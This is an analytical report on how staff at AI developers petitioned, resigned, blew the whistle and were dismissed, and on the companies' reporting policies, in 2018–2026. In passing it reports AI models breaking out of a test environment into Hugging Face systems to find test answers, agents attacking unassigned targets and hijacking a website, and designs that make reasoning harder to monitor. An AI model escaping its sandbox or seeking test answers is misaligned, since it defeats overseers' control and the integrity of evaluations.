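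In April several hundred Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. According to press reports, Google agreed to such work within days. Their request resembled the one that had succeeded in 2018, but Google now had more to lose by refusing. Military AI contracts were larger, rivals had already signed, and the government had just shown that it would punish a company that refused. The petition also had far fewer signatures than the one in 2018, even though the company had grown.

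### A warning that delayed a launch

A quieter case at Anthropic went better for the people who objected. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on it. In February 2025, members of the safety team warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that the upcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

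The safety team had several advantages. Anthropic's safety framework already specified which abilities would require stronger safeguards, so the team was asking the company to follow its own rule. A few days of testing could settle the question. And Amodei, by this account, agreed with the principle even though he called the delay painful. On the five-part test, the information reached Amodei and led to a judgement, but he also wanted the launch and could have refused the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of his choice on one occasion than of an oversight mechanism.

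### A petition that the chief executive signed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. On 28 July, about a week after the disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress.

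They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option to slow down later but did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The statement had many more signatories than earlier warnings by AI staff. Only 13 people signed a 2024 letter asking AI companies to be more open to criticism, The Spokesman-Review reported. But the statement's signatories were still a small minority of the workforce, according to a count that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The count used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each company.

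| Company | Signatories | Estimated staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

It is hard to call the statement dissent, because Amodei signed it, along with several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, which may partly explain why the share of employees who signed was three times as high there as at OpenAI. Anthropic may also attract more people who already worry about AI.

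*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list from the first day, which has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Nearly a quarter of them withheld their names, even though their chief executives or chief scientists had signed the petition. They may have feared a manager, a future employer or the attention.

Mowshowitz admires the wording because people who disagree about whether to slow down can still sign a request to prepare for it. But the request committed no employer to anything, and it would be hard to tell when the government had granted it. Some signatories went further in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, described a deadly race and called for coordination to slow it.

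### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The Polish outlet RMF24 reported in *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* that he had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AP reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

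Coxon thought coordination between American companies had become more realistic since the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also asked researchers to consider whether they were prepared to start training runs they did not fully understand, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

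Coxon disclosed no particular wrongdoing, though headlines called him a whistleblower. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety but was worried about where competition would lead. His colleagues already knew what he thought. "It's what we've all been saying," one of them wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times.

More employees became willing to warn publicly about the dangers of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning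 that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind published warnings within days.

This looks like Granovetter's threshold model, in which one person's action makes the next person's easier. Coxon went first and so may have had the lowest threshold. The July statement had probably lowered everyone else's threshold because it showed staff how many colleagues shared their concern.

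Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after the resignation. It began as a side project and aims to win stronger safeguards and help workers jointly hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin said many staff would be asking whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. Unlike a viral post, a lasting group could collect conditional promises. It could also judge a company against its published commitments. It is still unknown whether the coalition can win anything.

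### Five days in September

After the resignation, staff at several companies urged their top executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. He warned that some of them might not agree, Mint reported.

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law hindered this. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said that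 pacing did not mean halting training, so he was proposing less than some of his staff wanted.

Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Hassabis also backed the plan. President Trump did not. Within three days of the essay he had called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

### What changed afterwards

As a result of the commitment on evaluators, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems by 15 October. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

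This arrangement matters for dissent because Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A researcher can now raise a concern with someone who doesn't report to the chief executive and who can publish. However, Anthropic chose METR, and METR can't hold up a launch. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the companies with doing something useful but thinks they have not delivered the full access they promised.

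Changes to the pace of development took longer. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also introduced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to improve later ones, though he recommends a wait of at least 60 days. The company used the delay to move people into security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

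A six-week delay is real but small. METR had reported earlier in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. As a rough illustration, a company that stops for six weeks and then works at twice its old speed will, six weeks after restarting, be where it would have been had it kept working at the old speed without stopping.

OpenAI's record on slowing down is mixed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, and that its largest planned training run was on hold in mid-September. OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators, and it shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own safety tests. But on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.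 Pausing one run while starting another may be sensible, but it makes it hard for outsiders to measure whether the company is slowing down.

The government eventually acted too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, which was not quite what the July signatories had requested.

None of this settled the disagreement inside the companies. On 24 November, Axios published *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report based on more than two dozen sources. Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profits first or had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

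These two demands call for different measures. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't help if the company can't control the model. The company can also still use the model to build the next one. Keeping the model internal makes staff even more important as witnesses. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that it doesn't make the model safe.

The spokesperson also cited the delay to pretraining, so the decision to delay came before the article. The 14-day wait became public six days after the article, but an announcement that large was probably already in preparation.

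### Did staff move their leaders?

| Case | What staff asked for | Their leverage | What the company did | Did it last? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract, never build warfare technology | Scarce skills, refusals, bad publicity | Let the contract lapse, pledged not to build weapons | The pledge lasted until 2025 | The contract was small |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | More tests before launch | A written safety framework | Delayed the launch by about a week | It concerned one launch | Amodei already agreed |
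| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | Keep limits on surveillance and weapons | Publicity, threat of departures | Signed a deal, then tightened its wording | Too early to tell | Users were leaving |
| Google's classified work, 2026 | Refuse it | A smaller petition | Agreed to the work | No concession | Rivals had already signed |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government support for tools to pace AI | Numbers and senior names | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | No company had to change anything | Leaders already agreed |
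| Coxon and colleagues, 2026 | A slower pace, perhaps a temporary ban | Enormous publicity | Called for pacing, admitted evaluators, later delayed a model | Pretraining delay runs until at least January | Hugging Face, legislators, stock listings |

The last two rows are the hardest to interpret. Some evidence suggests that staff influenced their leaders. In July Amodei signed a statement that asked nobody to slow down, but by mid-September he was writing that companies must slow down. In between, his alignment lead had said publicly that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, and staff had asked executives for a pause. Altman discussed slowing down with his employees in the same week. Nolan attributes the earlier training pauses partly to the growing concern that had produced the July statement. The eventual delay to pretraining was also much closer to what worried staff wanted than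 embedded evaluators were.

The other reading is that leaders were drawing on a view they already held. Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction in May 2023 (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). In June 2026, before the petition, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing dangerous work (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). On 29 July, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a coordinated slowdown on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned.

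Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because of the Hugging Face incident, in which he saw a swarm of AI agents attack targets that nobody had given them. He does not cite pressure from staff. This is not conclusive, since a chief executive has some reason not to write that employees pressured him into a decision. But the first thing he offered, access for outside evaluators, was not what the July statement or Coxon had asked for.

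Outside pressure was also rising fast. The US government had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks that summer and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. On 4 September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on developers to agree on a common framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Reuters reported in the same period that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and that the company had kept the incident quiet.

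In *STATEMENT*, Congressman Gottheimer (2026) endorses the July petition and cites the break-ins and the warnings from staff together, so even one politician's motives are hard to separate.

Amodei may also have had a commercial motive for wanting a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown that binds everyone would hurt the leader less than slowing down alone, and it may preserve the lead. Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. However, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next model in the month it went public, which would be odd if marketing were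 its only motive.

Comparing companies provides a little more evidence. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX, was missing from the July signatories. Yet Musk endorsed Amodei's essay about as quickly as Altman did, so a chief executive's endorsement evidently didn't require a large petition by the company's own staff. But endorsements are easy to give, and a company that is behind has good reason to welcome a slowdown by the leaders. Anthropic, which had the most signatories relative to its size, went further in practice. But it also had the leader most committed to the idea beforehand, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of staff.

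The best reading of this evidence is that the break-in and the speed of progress alarmed staff and leaders together, and staff then affected the timing and publicity more than the direction. Coxon's post and his colleagues' replies made silence awkward for executives who had said similar things before. Without them, Amodei might well have published the same essay in October. Dated drafts or board papers could show whether he was already writing it, but nobody outside Anthropic has them.

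The two readings also overlap more than they seem to. If Anthropic's leaders already agreed with their staff, that may be partly because the company had spent years recruiting people who worried about AI and would leave if it stopped caring. This is real influence, but because it works through hiring, it would not show up as a concession to a petition.

### Shares, scarce skills and the price of leaving

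Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees there must stay six months before any of their shares vest (become theirs to keep), so he gave up all of his. He said this in an Axios interview described in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Losing the Anthropic shares made his warning more credible, because he had given up money to make it and no longer gained from a higher valuation of the company. Researchers who left other companies over safety had typically waited until their shares vested, which is understandable, but a danger could arise before then.

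Shares discourage dissent even when nobody retaliates, because staff who win a delay may lower the value of what they own. The researcher in the earlier example would give up $400,000 for a later launch and thought a memo had a 5 percent chance of achieving it. If that researcher also holds $3 million in shares and expects a delay to reduce their price by 5 percent, success would cost the researcher $150,000. The delay is then worth only $250,000 to the researcher, and the memo's expected value falls from $20,000 to $12,500. A stock market listing makes this effect easier to see, since the share price moves every day. It may also make it easier for staff with vested shares to leave, because they can eventually sell them.

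Scarce skills, by contrast, give staff leverage. The most forceful use of that leverage so far came in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. The episode shows how much power a united workforce can have over a developer, but the staff used that power to restore a chief executive. Staff who want to slow their company down have never been close to unanimous.

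Recruits may have more influence than petitioners. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Amodei is an interested party, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The mechanism is still plausible, because employers normally learn little from losing a recruit, and a stated reason gives them something they can act on. It doesn't work for people who, like Coxon, have concluded that no developer is careful enough.

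AI may also be reducing the leverage staff have from being hard to replace. In September Anthropic disclosed that Claude could lead about 26 percent of the company's research and development tasks with people only supervising, up from zero in February. The company had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, a Greek summary of a Washington Post report.

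In Gehlbach's bargaining model, automation can stop staff from organising. In the earlier example, staff organised because that brought them 0.35 instead of 0.3. If automation raises what the company can get without them from 0.2 to 0.4, organising brings only 0.25, so they stay silent. The company now has less to lose if they leave, though the staff are as worried as before and the danger is no smaller.

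## Individual warnings and complaints at AI developers

A petition shows how many people share a worry. An insider who speaks alone can reveal a specific fact, such as a security weakness or a contract term that outsiders have never seen, but also takes on all the risk of speaking. In most of the public cases, the company and the insider disagree about what happened after the warning and why.

### A security memo to OpenAI's board

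Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from an employee forum. Executives told staff in April but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report republished by The Star.

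Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control superintelligence. He wrote a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and sent it to board members. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information broke the news of his dismissal and that of another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. They reported that OpenAI had accused both of leaking information, but that it was unclear what information.

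Aschenbrenner gave his side in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He said he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members, who pressed the leadership about security. Within days the leaders made their displeasure clear, and he received a formal warning from human resources.

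Months later, he said, a company lawyer questioned him about his views on security and his team's loyalty. The leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, which he described as normal practice at the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. By his account, OpenAI told him it would have given him only a warning for this if he had not already been warned over the memo.

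OpenAI said that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation". It also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined, CryptoSlate reported. But in his account, the incident happened after he had written his memo as an employee, so the two sides may have been talking about different incidents.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the memo did well on the first part of the five-part test. It reached people with power over the executives, and they asked questions. But the board had no duty to answer him, and the only consequence he could see was the warning he received. OpenAI later appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board and its new safety committee. Worries about Chinese espionage were growing across the industry by then, so the memo may not have influenced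 the appointment.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Aschenbrenner also turned down close to $1 million in equity because he would have had to sign a restrictive agreement to accept it. Other people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. The agreement also banned them from revealing that it existed, so those who signed could not warn colleagues who left later.

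Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, sets out what followed:

- On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the shares at stake made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets put their value at $1.7 million to $2 million.
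- On 17 May Vox published an investigation by Kelsey Piper into the agreements. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours.
- On 18 May Altman said that OpenAI would not cancel any former employee's vested equity.

OpenAI then dropped the promise not to criticise the company from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Altman apologised and said he had not known that the agreements let the company take back equity. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of those provisions and approved them.

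OpenAI also said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares. But a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out. For someone with $1.7 million at stake, even a 10 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $170,000. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

The reversal spread to Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. However, OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another developer could still write the same clause into its contracts.

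### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction, and said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from discussing what they knew. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline. Google did not comment.

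The signatories made four requests of AI developers, which have fared differently.

| Request | How far developers have met it |
|---|---|
| Stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism | Mostly met at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most other developers have not said clearly where they stand |
| Provide anonymous ways to report | Partly met. OpenAI's hotline opened about two months before the letter |
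| Support a culture of open criticism | Partly met. Many staff criticised their employers publicly in 2026, but OpenAI later dismissed three of them for reasons they dispute |
| Don't retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks | Least met. OpenAI bans retaliation for raising concerns, but it's unclear how far this protects someone who goes to the press |

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, an outside scorecard from January 2026, gives a rough comparison. According to AIWI, Anthropic scored ten out of ten for stating that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing, while OpenAI and Google scored seven and Meta and xAI zero.

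Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for offering few details. The criticism is fair, although the restrictions they were protesting against would partly explain the lack of detail. Outsiders therefore had to judge the warning mainly by who had signed it. All four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed under his own name and still leads a research team there.

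### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers took the dispute over contracts to the SEC, alleging that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the terms appeared to require employees to get permission first. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

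No SEC action on the complaint has become public, but five senators wrote to Altman that month. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote in August and introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers the following May. OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024, but by then it had faced months of bad publicity as well as the complaint.

The choice of regulator also limited what the complaint could achieve. The SEC can act against companies that stop people from reporting to it, but it doesn't decide whether an AI model is safe to release, so people who feared a dangerous model based their complaint on a contract.

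### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations with verified adults. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan, and the company's advisory council on well-being and AI asked it to reconsider. OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, after a leave of absence.

OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode" after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, according to *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with her views on adult mode or any other issue she had raised.

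OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March after pushback from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Investors had been alarmed when xAI's Grok produced illegal sexual images of children, and OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages was wrong more than 10 percent of the time, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). OpenAI also closed its Sora video app that week, so it was already cutting back on consumer products. OpenAI eventually did what Beiermeister had wanted, but that doesn't show why it dismissed her.

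### Three researchers who worked with outsiders

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives people a chance to spot bad intentions. OpenAI had changed its designs so that a model could think longer before writing each word or word fragment of that reasoning. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, this seems to make models more capable but may leave less for people to read. The researchers had objected internally to such designs.

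OpenAI suspected three researchers of passing secrets about model designs to an outside researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent that person disappearing messages on the app Signal. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account in the Hindustan Times.

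The researchers say the company gave them different reasons for firing them, none in writing. Korbak says it objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says it told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and denies sharing any intellectual property. Wang says it fired her for opening an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked for that access to be removed, and says she reported her mistake within minutes. In an open letter, the three added that they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

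OpenAI replied the next day that the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement, which doesn't specify the breach.

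The company may have had a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, which are among its most valuable secrets. Disappearing messages make it hard to check what someone has shared, though people also use them for ordinary privacy. Anthropic is also cautious about model designs, and told its employees not to share architectures with the METR staff it had admitted. An Anthropic researcher worried about unreadable reasoning would therefore also be barred from showing METR the design.

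OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the letter that keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring needs an industry-wide commitment. Later in October the company disclosed a trial in which METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had placed researchers at the company, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings. Before the dismissals, OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the letter may have helped to protect that plan but didn't lead to it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that on 31 October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed.

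### Google, Meta and xAI

Fewer cases have come from other developers. Google had a public dispute in 2020 with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her.

Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her critical book *Careless People*. Her dispute wasn't mainly about AI safety, but the same method would work just as well in a dispute that was. A former xAI engineer alleges in a California lawsuit that the company fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety, bias and other risks in Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

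These cases do not show that OpenAI treats its critics worst. OpenAI attracts more press attention than most of its competitors, and it hired many people who cared enough about safety to speak. A company whose staff are too frightened to complain, or have no interest in doing so, would produce no cases at all. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter for asking developers to publish their whistleblowing policies.

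### Which routes brought a response

| Case | Route | First visible response | Change to safety practice | Change to rules on speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's memo | Board | Within days, by his account: questions to executives and a warning to him | None confirmed | None |
| Exit agreements | Press | Within a day of publication | None | OpenAI dropped the term |
| Right to Warn | Open letter | A company statement | None confirmed | Some, mixed with the effects of the exit agreements |
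| SEC complaint | Regulator, then legislators | Senators wrote within the month | None | OpenAI published its policy three months later |
| Adult mode | Internal objection | Two delays, then shelving after five months | OpenAI dropped the product, for several reasons | None |
| Three researchers | Internal objection, then open letter | Company reply in one day | A trial with outside assessors, already promised | None announced |

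Press coverage brought the fastest concession, but it was an easy one to make. OpenAI gave up the right to silence former employees and postponed no product. Executives can change a contract in a day, while a change to security or testing takes money and time, and the public can't easily tell whether it has happened. The response to Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was similar, though it came from outside the company. Members of Congress called for new rules within the week, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, but a call for rules doesn't oblige a company to act.

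Better rules on speech are still worth having. Without Kokotajlo's refusal, former staff might still be unable to say what they saw, and boards and regulators can't act on dangers they haven't heard about. But five of the six cases produced no confirmed change in safety practice beyond what the company had already planned, and in the sixth, investors also wanted the change.

### Why outsiders can seldom settle a claim of retaliation

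A dismissed employee may really have broken a rule, but the company may have enforced it only because the employee was a nuisance. To find out, an outsider would need to know how the company treated colleagues who broke the same rule without criticising anyone. Aschenbrenner says that others often shared drafts with outside researchers, and the three researchers say that they followed the working norms of the time. OpenAI has the records needed to check both claims.

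An AI developer has little incentive to publish the details of a dismissal. OpenAI says that it generally keeps employment matters private, which protects dismissed staff as well as the company. A company's denial of retaliation is weak evidence, because a company that had retaliated would deny it too. The dismissed person's account can't settle whether the company retaliated either, because they have a reputation to defend and perhaps a legal claim to bring.

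Even complete dismissal figures wouldn't show whether a particular employee was dismissed for raising concerns. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom have raised serious concerns, and it dismisses 2 percent of the others each year for misconduct. If it treated everyone alike, it would dismiss about two of the 100. Dismissing five would look suspicious, although chance alone would produce five or more about one year in twenty. If the company is retaliating, about three of the five were dismissed for speaking up, but outsiders can't tell which three. In practice, outsiders don't even have these figures. They hear about some of the five and almost nothing about the 95 who raised concerns and kept their jobs.

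A lawsuit can force a company to hand over emails and testimony, but it takes years, and an arbitration clause may keep the dispute private. Meanwhile, colleagues have to decide whether to speak up themselves. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that the impossibility of proving retaliation in the January case itself sends a message to everyone still at the company. Staff who weigh the risk of speaking up rely on their own estimate of how likely retaliation is, and an unexplained dismissal can raise that estimate even if the company had a good reason for it.

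### Concerns that never become public

Concerns that managers resolve rarely become public, because the employee is satisfied, the company does not want to publicize a near miss, and confidentiality rules cover the details. The warning that delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an exception, known publicly only because Bloomberg reported it. OpenAI says its staff debate safety every day, often very critically. If so, some of those debates must have changed a test or a launch date without the public finding out.

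The public record therefore consists mostly of failures. Like the famous cases that Beri and Baker studied, it can't be used to estimate how often internal channels work. Koch wants developers to publish how many reports they receive and how each one ended, Transformer reported. Those figures would include the successes missing from the public record. In late 2025 OpenAI was the only major developer with a published policy, and it had not committed to releasing them.

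## What the companies' own reporting policies promise

In December 2025 Anthropic became the second major AI developer to publish a reporting policy. OpenAI, the first, replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026.

These documents show who may report, who reads the report and what should happen next, but not whether managers follow the rules or staff trust them. In the Australian and New Zealand survey, organisations with weak written policies supported whistleblowers at least as often as those with strong ones. Many insiders interviewed for AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their policies, did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on it. This is a single account, but a nervous employee would have no safe way to check it.

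A company's reporting policy can show that protections for staff are weak more reliably than it can show that they are strong. The company can break a written promise, but staff have even less to rely on if the promise was never written down.

### A researcher's route through OpenAI's policy

Suppose the invented case happened at OpenAI: the launch team has cancelled the second round of tests, and the researcher has about twenty worrying transcripts and nine days before the release. The researcher could take these steps under the *Raising Concerns Policy* that OpenAI (2026) published in January:

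1. The researcher raises the problem in normal discussion, for example with a manager or in a launch meeting. Managers have a duty to take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly.
2. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, the researcher can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. The line accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance exchange messages with the reporter.
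3. Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject. Its aim is to find out whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information.
4. If Compliance thinks they are, it can leave the decision with them. Otherwise it can take the concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises those leaders on whether a model's safeguards are adequate, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.
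5. Compliance tells the researcher when the review has ended.

Interns and contractors can use OpenAI's policy, and a safety concern can be any good-faith worry that the company's technology might harm customers, other people or society. The person raising it doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI promises to protect people who turn out to be wrong, but not those who knowingly make false or misleading reports. That limit seems sensible, since prosecutors in the Hamburg experiment investigated fewer reports when even people who made false ones were protected.

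OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle acts, such as isolating someone at work, but excludes honest feedback and performance management. This exception could matter a great deal because Burris found that managers gave worse ratings to people who challenged existing policy, and a manager who does this may sincerely believe the rating is fair.

The researcher's concern could easily stop at Compliance. The launch team may well be the right team to decide on tests, and it may already have seen the twenty transcripts. If so, Compliance could close the review without anyone outside the launch team judging whether that team should have cancelled the tests.

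### Misconduct or a safety concern?

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or security breaches, more formally than safety concerns. It states that a safety review is "not considered a formal investigation".

| | Misconduct report | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the reviewers | Did someone break a law or company policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
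| Reviewers | Usually investigators from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, an update within 30 days | None stated |
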